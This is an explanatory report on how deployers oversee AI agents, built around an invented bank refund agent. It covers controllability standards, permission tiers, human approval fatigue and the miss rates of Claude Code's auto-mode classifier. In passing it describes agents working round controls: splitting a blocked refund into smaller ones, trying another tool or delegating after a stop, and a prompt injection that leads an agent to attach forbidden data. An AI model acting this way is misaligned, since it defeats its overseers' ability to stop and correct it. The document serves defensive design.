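# Controlling AI Agents in Real-World Deployment and Demonstrating Their Safety to Institutions

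## What it means for an agent to be controllable

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools that act on other systems. For example, a bank's agent can look up a customer's account and pay a refund, whereas a chatbot can only explain how to claim one. Organisations began deploying agents on a large scale in 2025, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that doubts about agents' reliability, security and trustworthiness have become a barrier to adoption. The organisation that puts an agent to work (its deployer) is responsible for what the agent does. Its staff must therefore be able to see what the agent is doing and step in, and to show regulators, auditors, customers and insurers that they can. Both depend on a property that engineers call controllability.

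### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as a model that directs its own process instead of following a fixed script. The agent makes a plan, takes a step, checks the result and revises the plan, repeating this loop until it finishes or has to consult someone. For example, an agent given the receipts from an employee's business trip reads each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, and submits the claim. If the expenses system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent might pause to ask whether it should fetch the company's expenses policy before trying again.

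The model only produces output, mostly text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, turns some of that output into action. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) describes the cycle. The harness assembles the material for the model to read and sends it. It then separates the model's output into plain text and tool calls, each of which is a request to run an outside function, such as reading an account. It applies the deployer's permission rules to each call, carries out the calls that pass, adds the results to the session and starts again. It can also store the trajectory, the full sequence of steps on one task. There is therefore always a step between the model proposing an action and the action happening, and much of the engineering of control takes place there. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what the model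 sees, which tools it may call and when execution may stop.

Anthropic uses "harness" differently, to mean the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates, such as an instruction to flag any expense above $100. Liu means the software, which is the sense that matters for control. An instruction to flag large expenses works only if the model follows it, while code that holds every expense above $100 works whatever the model does.

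In this invented example, a bank uses an agent to handle 2,000 customer complaints about charges a day. Each request takes eight tool calls: the agent reads the message, fetches the account, finds the charge, looks up the refund rules, checks for earlier refunds, issues the refund, adds a note to the account record and sends the customer a confirmation. To keep the sums simple, every request ends in one refund, £60 on average. The agent therefore makes 16,000 tool calls and refunds £120,000 a day. The first five calls in each request only read information, which leaves 6,000 calls a day that move money, change a record or send a message.

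### The ISO/IEC account

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024), a voluntary technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, gives a general account of controllability. It covers automated AI systems of every kind, and its examples include a vehicle and a system that assesses credit applications, so applying it to a language-model agent takes some interpretation.

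ISO/IEC defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller, either an authorised person or another outside system, to intervene in its functioning. The system must be able to represent its state to the controller well enough for the controller to control it. It must also be able to accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes.

A "state" is a stage of operation. ISO/IEC recommend choosing states that are meaningful to the business, last long enough to be tested, appear in a log or similar record, and have a defined way to enter them. For the refund agent, the states might be gathering facts, refund proposed, refund issued, customer informed, and paused. The harness can report all of these, so nobody needs to understand the model's internal numbers. ISO/IEC concede that nobody can determine in advance everything a deep-learning model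 might output, so unidentified states can always exist. They also class uncertain states as unsafe. If the log feed breaks and the bank cannot tell whether the agent has issued a refund, the agent is by definition in an unsafe state, even if nothing has gone wrong.

The condition about instructions is harder to meet than it looks. If a supervisor presses "pause" and the harness makes no further tool calls, the system has executed the instruction. But if the button only adds a request to stop to the model's context, the pause depends on whether the model complies. Stop functions in the surrounding software may also be unreliable. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) reports that the pause, cancel and approval functions of independently designed agent frameworks share recurring failures.

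ISO/IEC define control points as the parts of a system's interface where someone can apply control. The refund agent might have four: the pause command, the maximum refund, the switch for outgoing messages and the queue of incoming requests. The queue was not built for control, but it counts because closing it stops new work and ISO/IEC allow ordinary functions to serve as control points.

A span of control is the subset of control points that suits a particular purpose. If the bank suspects fraud, the right span covers the refund function but not messaging, so that customers still get replies. Pausing the whole agent would also stop the fraud, but would leave every honest customer waiting. Disabling only messaging would not stop the refunds. According to ISO/IEC, control is effective only if the controller uses the correct span, the side effects are acceptable and the control works as intended.

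Transfer of control changes who holds the control points but applies no control by itself. Suppose the bank's operations manager hands control of the refund limit to the fraud desk at six each evening. The manager has to release it (disengagement) and the fraud desk has to take it over (engagement), preferably with a confirmation. If the manager logs off at six and the fraud desk logs on at ten past, nobody can change the limit for ten minutes, and each may believe the other can. ISO/IEC ask designers to reduce this uncertainty, which can arise on the system's side as well as the controller's.

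The cost of control is the time, energy and other resources that an intervention uses, together with its effects on the outside world. If requests reach the refund agent evenly round the clock, an hour's pause delays refunds to about 83 customers, worth £5,000 in total. That delay may be justified during a fraud but not during a false alarm.

Intervening is usually meant to bring the agent to a safe state, one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Pausing the agent does not guarantee this. If the pause comes after the agent has sent a refund but before it has added its note to the account, the agent may find no trace of the payment when it resumes and pay again. The pause is safe only if the account record matches the payments made. An out-of-control state is an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for, or cannot execute, instructions that would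 otherwise be feasible. ISO/IEC list broken communications, limited resources and security among the causes. For example, a network fault might cut the supervisor's console off from the harness while the harness can still reach the payment system. The agent would then be out of control even if every refund it issued in the next hour were correct.

The specification's most useful idea is probably its separation of safety from correct operation. ISO/IEC give the example of an AI system that wrongly predicts a high repayment risk and blocks a loan. The system has failed to operate as specified, but it has not entered an unsafe state. They hold that the reverse can also happen. Suppose the bank's rules let the refund agent refund any duplicate charge under £100 without checking the account's age. A gang discovers this and opens several hundred accounts, and the agent pays each claim according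 to the rules. The agent is unsafe even though it is operating as specified, and a monitor that compared its behaviour with the rules would raise no alarm. The bank therefore needs to monitor consequences, such as total refunds to new accounts, and be able to stop an agent that is operating as specified.

### Five properties, and a demand on the model

*Position* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026) starts from language-model agents and defines controllability as an AI system's ability to remain reliably open to interruption, override, redirection and constraint by explicit control signals while it runs, without losing its ordinary usefulness when no signal is present. The usefulness requirement rules out trivial ways of achieving control, such as a bank never switching its agent on.

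They then name five properties:

- **Authority.** Control signals have a clear order of rank, and a safety constraint higher up reliably beats a user's goal or the agent's own plan. A fraud hold outranks a customer's plea for an exception.
- **Interruptibility.** A stop takes effect in time and ends the whole effort. An agent that writes a polite refusal and then tries a different tool, or delegates the job to another agent, has not stopped.
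- **Runtime enforceability.** Controls bind while the agent is in service, by blocking forbidden calls or ending the run. Encouraging good behaviour in training is not enough.
- **Persistence.** A control stays in force through long tasks, many turns of conversation and prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. A hold placed at nine in the morning still holds at five, whatever customers have written in the meantime.
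- **Auditability.** Someone can later inspect the record of control decisions and attribute them.

Much of this has a counterpart in the ISO/IEC account. Runtime enforceability is close to the requirement that the system execute instructions, and persistence resembles what ISO/IEC call the stability of a state. Auditability adds to the two conditions, because representing the agent's state to a supervisor now does not guarantee that an investigator can reconstruct it months later.

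The two accounts disagree about where control sits. ISO/IEC hold that an AI system does not control itself. They treat a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and an outside one that provides control. Li and colleagues also sketch an architecture in which every tool call passes through an outside layer that can block, redirect or pause it, but they want the agent itself to stop when told to. On ControlBench, their test of agents under explicit restrictions, an agent can fail by continuing to plan toward a forbidden goal after a stop signal. If the refund agent keeps planning a refund while the harness blocks every payment, Li and colleagues could count that as a failure. On the ISO/IEC account, the bank arguably still has control, because the system as a whole accepted the instruction and changed state.

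For a bank, control from outside the model seems the better foundation. Staff can switch off the refund function and check that no money leaves, which gives them stronger grounds for confidence than knowing that the model complied yesterday. Bengio and colleagues advise developers to build shutdown mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with. Still, staff often need the model's cooperation to redirect an agent, even if they can stop it without that cooperation. For example, software can cap refunds at £30, but it cannot by itself make the model write a sensible explanation to a customer who expected £60. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tests whether five agents from three vendors comply with a halt request that they read in the middle of a task.

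### Alignment, security, reliability and human oversight

People often confuse controllability with alignment, security, reliability and oversight. An agent can be aligned, secure or reliable without being controllable, and it can be controllable even if no one oversees it.

Alignment concerns whether a model, left alone, tends to follow the preferences and rules its developers intended. A well-aligned refund agent tries to pay the right amount to the right person, but a supervisor may still be unable to halt it halfway through.

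Security means protection against attackers, and an agent can be secure without being controllable. It might resist every prompt injection and still have no working pause command. But control depends on security, because attackers can target the control points. Someone who steals the supervisor's login can raise the refund limit, which is one reason the ISO/IEC definition requires a human controller to be *authorised*.

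Reliability means consistently performing as required. An agent that gets 99.9% of refunds right would still make about two mistakes a day at this bank's volume, and controllability determines what staff can do about them. When an agent follows a bad rule, as with the gang and its new accounts, greater reliability can even make the bank lose money faster.

Human oversight is the arrangement by which people make decisions about the agent. ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite for it. If a bank can pause its agent but has nobody on duty at night to decide when to do so, the agent is controllable but has no oversight during those hours. Staff who watch an agent on a live dashboard but have no way to intervene do not control it. Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction, with separate principles for interruptibility, auditability and human oversight. Their interruptibility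 principle covers reversing what the agent has done as well as halting it, whereas Li and colleagues do not list reversal among their five properties.

"Control" has another meaning in risk management, where, as ISO/IEC note, it refers to an organisation's ability to restrict activities that create risk. This causes misunderstandings in meetings. When a risk manager asks about the bank's control of refunds, they may mean a policy that caps refunds, but the engineer may answer by describing the pause command.

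### Would better alignment make control unnecessary?

Li and colleagues consider the objection that failures to yield are simply failures of alignment. On this view, better models will learn safety rules and whose instructions take priority, and will defer to oversight, so they won't need a separate system to restrain them.

They reply that alignment shapes how the system behaves by default, while controllability concerns whether it remains subject to authority when the default is insufficient, contested or unsafe. They accept that stronger alignment is valuable, but want control for when alignment is imperfect or uncertain.

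This reply is only half convincing as applied to the model. If a good model yields to legitimate stop signals, then a sufficiently aligned model will yield, and that part of controllability becomes part of alignment. Experiments run mainly on one model in one agent framework cannot settle what better-aligned models would do. The case for outside control is much stronger, and it holds even when the model behaves well. Suppose the bank learns that a card processor has sent it thousands of false duplicate charges. The refund agent is acting in good faith on bad data. Better values would not enable it to detect the processor's error, so the bank still has to stop it. The bank also cannot directly verify that its model is aligned, and an auditor is even less able to do so.

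Another objection is that guardrails (filters and checks on the model's inputs and outputs) already provide the control. Li and colleagues answer that most guardrails inspect one prompt, response or action at a time, so an agent may comply with one block and look for a way round it. If the bank's software rejects any refund above £100, a £180 refund will fail, but two of £90 will each pass. Catching this requires tracking the whole trajectory. This is a fair criticism of guardrails that don't do so, but one that did would be hard to distinguish from the control layer Li and colleagues call for, which includes guardrails as components.

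### What makes control expensive

Li and colleagues concede that control has drawbacks. A bad control layer blocks harmless work, requests human intervention when it isn't needed, adds its own failure modes and raises the question of who has the right to override the agent. They think it can be reasonable to favor flexibility when little is at stake, but that the harm from losing control may outweigh these drawbacks once agents handle money, private data or code. In production, the drawbacks come mainly from four things.

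**Volume** comes first because it makes the others worse. Sixteen thousand tool calls a day is one every five or six seconds, which no person can follow. Bengio and colleagues accept that people cannot approve every action once agents take long sequences of them.

If we assume a quick reviewer who needs 30 seconds per call, approving all of the refund agent's calls would take 133 hours of **staff time** a day, or about 18 people working seven and a half hours each. They would probably do it badly, too. Anthropic observes that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval, and Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem as approval fatigue, in which people get used to the prompts and approve without looking.

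**Delay** depends on whether software or a person checks each call. For a request of eight calls, an automatic check that took a tenth of a second per call would add less than a second in total, while a human queue with a ten-minute wait before each call would add 80 minutes. Anthropic describes the trade-off in terms of autonomy, saying that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of its usefulness, while one that never stops to ask risks misreading what the user wanted.

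Some actions **cannot be reversed**, so the danger is in controlling them too late. ISO/IEC warn that a system cannot always restore what it has changed. The bank can easily correct the refund agent's account notes, but not a confirmation message the customer has already read, and it may be unable to recover a refund the recipient has withdrawn. A stop command prevents further losses but does not bring back the money already lost. The bank therefore has a reason to focus its limited checking on the 2,000 payments and leave the 10,000 read-only calls mostly to software, although reading private data has its own risks.

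### What "institutional-grade" can mean

Vendors often call their agents institutional-grade. Arcesium, which sells software to investment firms, announced a platform that it says builds "institutional-grade compliance, auditability, and governance" into every agent workflow. OmniPhi (2026) promises "institutional-grade capabilities" to people trading from home, meaning something like the research tools, dedicated machines and fast execution of a professional trading desk. Neither announcement cites a standard for checking the label, and none appears to exist.

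The term "institutional-grade" can still be useful if it refers to evidence. An agent's controls are institutional-grade in this sense when a responsible party who did not build the system, such as a bank's risk officer, auditor, regulator or insurer, can check that they work. This test is demanding by current standards. Anthropic says that companies each use their own methods to test how well their agent systems resist prompt injection, and that nobody independently verifies the results.

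Such a party could check documentation of the harness, which Liu proposes that institutions document in its own right: which tools it exposes, which actions need approval, how far each credential reaches, how it handles interruptions and what it stores. ISO/IEC provide tests of controllability and sample layouts for the documents those tests should produce. A safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can combine this material.

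An auditor can check that the refund agent can be paused by using the record of an unannounced drill, if it shows when the supervisor gave the order to pause, when the last refund went out, and whether the account notes matched the payments afterwards. A sentence about a pause function in the supplier's brochure gives the auditor nothing to check. The drill record is stronger evidence if the auditor can take the payment times from the bank's ledger instead of a log kept by the team that built the agent.

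## Deciding what the agent may do alone and what a person must approve

Before a bank can test a pause command or keep a record of approvals, it has to decide which actions its agent may take alone and which a person must approve. Data Protection Report, a legal blog, suggests first asking what the system may do, what it may not do, and how it enforces those limits. The blog argues that ordinary code should set the limits in advance, because nobody can fully control what a language model outputs.

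### Sorting actions into four tiers

A deployer can put each action in one of four tiers. In the automatic tier, the agent acts and the harness logs the action. Under sampled review, the agent also acts immediately, but a person later checks a random share of the results. Under prior approval, the harness holds the tool call until an authorised person accepts or refuses it. In the forbidden tier, software outside the model blocks the action whatever the model proposes.

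The first step is to list everything the agent's tools make possible, including things the agent has no reason to do. If the refund tool accepts any account number, the agent can pay a stranger, even if its instructions mention only the customer who complained. A tool's name is a poor guide to what it can do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model sort tools by consequence, such as spending, sending or deleting, using their names, descriptions and input formats. When Yan simulated banning each kind of action, the model's labels let through 14% of the tools that should have been blocked. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the rate for ordinary ones may be lower, but someone who knows the payment system should still check the list.

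The deployer then rates each action on four things, starting with reversibility. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that whether an action can be undone depends on what the tool does and how difficult or expensive it is to undo in practice, not on who authorised it. A manager's signature does not make a payment recoverable, but the bank can change the tool so that mistakes can be caught. If the payment system holds every refund for an hour before releasing it, staff have an hour to cancel a bad one.

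The size of the harm includes the harm from the worst single mistake and the total harm if the agent repeats a small mistake all day. Sensitivity concerns the data the agent reads or passes on. Speed is how soon the harm follows the action, compared with how long someone would need to notice.

Asking questions in a fixed order is better than averaging these ratings, because a lost payment is just as serious when no private data was involved. If no legitimate request ever needs the action, it should be forbidden. If one mistake could cause a serious loss that nobody can undo in time, a person should approve the action first. If single mistakes are tolerable but repeated ones are not, a person should review a sample of the actions. Everything else can be automatic. These rules give the following result for the invented refund agent.

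| Action (invented example) | Can the bank undo it? | Harm | Data | Speed | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's message; look up the refund rules | Nothing to undo | Very low | Customer's own words | Instant | Automatic |
| Read that customer's account, charges and earlier refunds | No, but the data stays inside the bank | Low | Private, financial | Instant | Automatic |
| Read any other customer's account | No | High | Private, financial | Instant, and easy to repeat | Forbidden |
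| Refund up to £200 | Only until the customer withdraws it | Low each time, high if repeated | Little | Seconds | Sampled review |
| Refund more than £200 | Only until the customer withdraws it | High | Little | Seconds | Prior approval |
| Refund more than the original charge, or pay a different account | Only until the recipient withdraws it | High | Little | Seconds | Forbidden |
| Add a note to the account record | Yes | Low, but a wrong note can lead to a second refund | Private | Hours or days | Sampled review |
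| Send the standard confirmation | No | Low, because the wording is fixed | Little | Instant | Automatic |
| Send a message in its own words | No | Medium: a false promise or another customer's details | Possibly private | Instant | Prior approval |
| Change its own refund limit or permissions | Yes, but not the refunds paid meanwhile | Very high | None | Instant | Forbidden |

The refund tool appears in three tiers, depending on the amount and the recipient, so a rule that allows all refunds would be too coarse. Irreversibility alone does not determine an action's tier either. Nobody can unsend the standard confirmation, but its fixed wording limits what can go wrong. The law may also require human oversight of an action that the bank would be willing to automate, and government cyber agencies advise keeping agents to low-risk tasks.

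### The review load

If a reviewer needs two minutes per refund, checking all 2,000 takes about 67 hours a day. That is nine people working seven and a half hours each, which may be as many as the bank employed on refunds before it had an agent. If the bank instead reviews only refunds over £200, and these make up 5% of the total, the 100 reviews take 3.3 hours. If those refunds average £400, they come to £40,000 of the day's £120,000, so the bank checks a third of the money in one-twentieth of the time.

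Staff review a random 5% of the other 1,900 refunds. Those 95 refunds take another 3.2 hours, which brings the total to roughly one full-time job, before counting nights, weekends and holidays. If the agent makes two mistakes a day, the sample will include one of them about every ten days, so sampling is a poor way to stop individual errors. It is much better at finding patterns. If a faulty rule produced 300 bad refunds in one day, about 15 would be in the sample.

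The reviewer still has to recognise them. If the 15 came from the gang with its new accounts, a reviewer who checked refunds one by one could pass them all. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and need to assess actions while the agent is running. That is a fair objection to relying on samples for irreversible actions, but assessing small refunds live would again take the 67 hours.

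### Levels of autonomy

The tiers apply to actions. Much of the literature instead gives the whole agent a level of autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers mean it to operate without user involvement. They describe five levels by the role left to the user:

1. As an operator, the user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request. A complaints clerk handles the case and asks the agent to find the charge.
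2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time. The clerk phones the merchant while the agent checks for earlier refunds.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice while the agent leads. The clerk can comment, request changes and pause the agent, but may have no way to take over the work directly.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires consent.
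5. As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

Scales like this are old. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels to sort agents by risk. It traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment and compares it with the SAE levels for self-driving cars.

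Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. Even a very capable agent can be required to ask before every step. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised all day has high autonomy and low agency. The bank can therefore reduce the risk from large refunds either by requiring approval for them or by giving the agent a tool that cannot pay them.

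But the scheme does not determine which actions need consent at level 4. Feng and colleagues list this as an open question because it may be hard for an agent to tell which actions are consequential. Two banks could both describe their agents as level 4 even if one requires approval above £200 and the other above £20,000. A single level also hides differences between one agent's actions. The refund agent, for example, reads accounts on its own but waits for a person's approval before paying £300.

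The word "user" also causes a problem, because Feng and colleagues use it only for whoever makes the initial request. For the refund agent, that is the customer, who should not approve the refund. The levels only make sense here if bank staff take the user's place.

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A new tool would mean renewing the certificate. To find an agent's level, they would first run it alone on a set of tasks, then add more and more human involvement until it reached a chosen success rate. This measures how much help the agent needs, which is different from how much freedom it should have. With the success rate set at 99%, a refund agent that got 99% of cases right without help would count as level 5 while making 20 mistakes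 a day. Feng and colleagues themselves say that an agent that can do something dangerous after one easy approval may be about as risky as one that needs no approval.

### How much autonomy deployers give

In 2025, most organisations that used agents in production or pilots tightly limited what the agents could do alone. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November of that year, then concentrated on the 86 survey responses that described systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents in this group who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said ten or fewer, including 47% who said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan freely. Some agents could only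 read data, and others proposed actions for an expert to carry out.

Pan and colleagues conclude that teams deliberately give up capability to keep control. The researchers recruited participants largely through events and professional networks, and they caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of prevalence. Step counts are also a crude measure of control. The refund agent finishes each request in eight tool calls, so a limit of ten would never stop it, however large the payment.

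Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports different results, partly because it covers different people. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, and a separate sample of 998,481 tool calls made by its business customers' software. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

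Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when needed. That may be right, but Anthropic acknowledges that these users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Judging by the reasons for interrupting, users also don't seem to have been catching many dangerous actions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, at 17%.

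Among the customers' tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these judgements and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the first figure as an upper bound. Involvement fell as work became harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. The 0.8% figure is a poor guide to a bank's risk, because half of all the calls came from software engineering, where most mistakes are easy to undo. Of the invented refund agent's 16,000 daily calls, 2,000 make payments and 2,000 send messages, so about a quarter are hard or impossible to reverse.

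Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively, rather than require them to approve every action. Anthropic sells agents and stands to gain from such a policy. Still, the 67 hours of reviewing are a reason to let the agent issue small refunds without approval, but not large ones, because a supervisor watching a dashboard is unlikely to interrupt a payment that takes seconds.

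In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, about how they decide what to let an agent do. Participants were comfortable granting limited, low-risk access, but were stricter about sensitive data, privileged access, destructive commands and anything outside the task. They said that how closely they checked depended on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. A deployer would want people to weigh roughly these considerations, but the findings are self-reported, and experiments on what people actually approve are less encouraging.

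### Why people approve things they should refuse

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is little evidence of careless approval, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too.

The better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

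This looks like habitual clicking, though the testers had less to lose than a real developer because they were not protecting their own code. Those who got through more than 50 prompts may also have been quicker and more careless than the rest. Even so, approval prompts that stop only one dangerous command in seven give little protection. Many people stop using prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions through without a prompt.

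Reviewers who pay attention can still miss errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations without checking them enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success in finding defects varied a lot. At the bank, a reviewer might similarly open the account and confirm that the charge exists, but never check whether the branch has already refunded it in cash.

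An approval request sometimes leaves out the fact the approver needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A malicious note from a vendor leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the file contains data the user said not to send. Any table that rates actions one at a time has the same weakness. For example, the refund agent may read a customer's account and may send messages, but a message that reveals the account to someone else is a breach.

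Time pressure makes these problems worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents act faster than people can review, and warns that reviewers may eventually lose the knowledge they need to object. Suppose a fault at a card processor sends the bank 1,000 large refund requests in one morning instead of the usual 100 a day. A reviewer with 3.3 hours would have about 12 seconds for each. The bank needs to decide beforehand to let the requests wait, because otherwise the reviewer will feel obliged to clear them.

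Yan also found that people approve actions nobody asked for. 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the out-of-scope ones. Some of the remaining approvals were probably deliberate. For example, most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which carries little risk. But a bank's reviewer is not spending their own money, and may sympathize with a customer and approve a refund that the rules don't permit. Actions that reviewers should always refuse belong in the forbidden tier.

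### Automatic permission decisions in Claude Code

In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing most of these prompts with software by making Claude Code's "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can review and reverse them later. A second model, called a classifier, decides whether to block any other action.

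The classifier first applies a fast yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking. The model reasons through an action at more length only if the filter flags it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so the agent cannot argue it into a bad decision and hostile text in a web page does not reach it. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

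In Anthropic's design account, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user intended, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. The 17% represents only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

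Anthropic ran the classifier on the 1,053 dangerous commands from the later study with paid testers. The classifier blocked 937 and missed 11%, while the testers blocked 143. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked the classifier with artificial cases. The classifier's miss rate on these cases fell from 12% to 7% after improvements.

So the classifier easily beat people who were clicking through prompts. Anthropic also reports that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

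None of this shows that a classifier beats a dedicated reviewer examining 100 large refunds with the evidence in front of them. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and it does not offer the mode as a substitute for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. The error rates also come from coding and may not carry over to banking. If they did, the classifier would wrongly block 0.4% of the refund agent's 6,000 daily payments, notes and messages, or 24 a day, which a bank could tolerate.

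### Comparing the remedies

In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved fewer malicious actions when the requests explained them better. Each of the 80 volunteers approved or refused 12 proposed actions, half of them malicious. Participants approved 55% of the malicious actions when they saw a short conventional prompt. Adding the exact details of the tool call reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of events reduced it to 33%. The fourth version contained the same facts as the log but put their combined consequence in one statement, such as that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and participants approved 24%.

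Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts at all. The summary added 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration, so this extra gain may not be real. Participants approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps, whether or not the facts were summarized. They were also slower and more cautious with the summary than with the short prompt. Their median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33, and their approval of legitimate actions fell from 92% to 86%. At 33 seconds each, the bank's 100 large refunds would take 55 minutes. The bank has allowed two minutes for each, which leaves time to open the evidence. It might wrongly refuse more of its honest customers, though probably fewer than in the experiment, where half of all requests were malicious.

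The facts must come from the harness's own record of events, as they do in this design, not from the agent's description of what it did. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks meant to exhaust reviewers or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

Letting reviewers do more than accept or refuse an action also helps. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which Bengio and colleagues describe, can let a person edit the details of a proposed action, for example by correcting £260 to £206. Salerno and colleagues recommend separating "not this action" from "not this approach", since an agent told only "not this action" may try the same thing another way.

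On its own, asking for approval less often helps less than one might expect. In Yan's experiment, one group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action before the day began. This cut the prompts from 18 to about 11 per person. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when prompted, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. The group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked about every action. The "never" rules stopped everything they covered. A deployer that requires prior approval for most actions because it can't decide whether to allow or forbid them is likely to get the same result.

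People scrutinize whole plans more than individual steps, or at least reject them more often. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes and 3% of individual requests. They may simply dislike the approach, and nobody has shown that they notice dangerous plans. They also approve a plan before the agent carries it out, so approval offers no protection against a prompt injection the agent reads along the way. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, cited by Salerno and colleagues, 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming only at the end. The refund agent follows the same plan 2,000 times a day, so approving it each time would be pointless. Plan approval makes sense for unusual batches, such as a proposal to refund 3,000 customers after a billing fault.

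A second reviewer is a traditional answer in banking, and Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* lists dual control for high-risk categories among the existing controls for AI agents. Two reviewers would probably tend to miss the same bad refunds, so if each missed 24%, the pair would probably miss more than the roughly 6% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier let through 116 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught 6 of them. Adding the testers' review to the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A second person who looks at the same screen under the same pressure may add just as little, while taking another 3.3 hours a day. It would be better to have the second reviewer check something else, such as the card processor's record of the charge.

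Automated pre-screening is the only remedy here that reduces the reviewer's work and may also catch more problems. Pan and colleagues describe teams that have a model score its confidence in each output, send the doubtful ones to experts and sample the rest. But the value of screening depends heavily on what happens to flagged cases. In one of Yan's groups, a model screened the 18 actions and correctly referred all seven that went beyond the task, but the participants still approved those actions 46% of the time. Claude Code avoids this by blocking first. For the refund agent, the screen could block clear breaches of the rules and send the reviewer only the cases that call for judgement.

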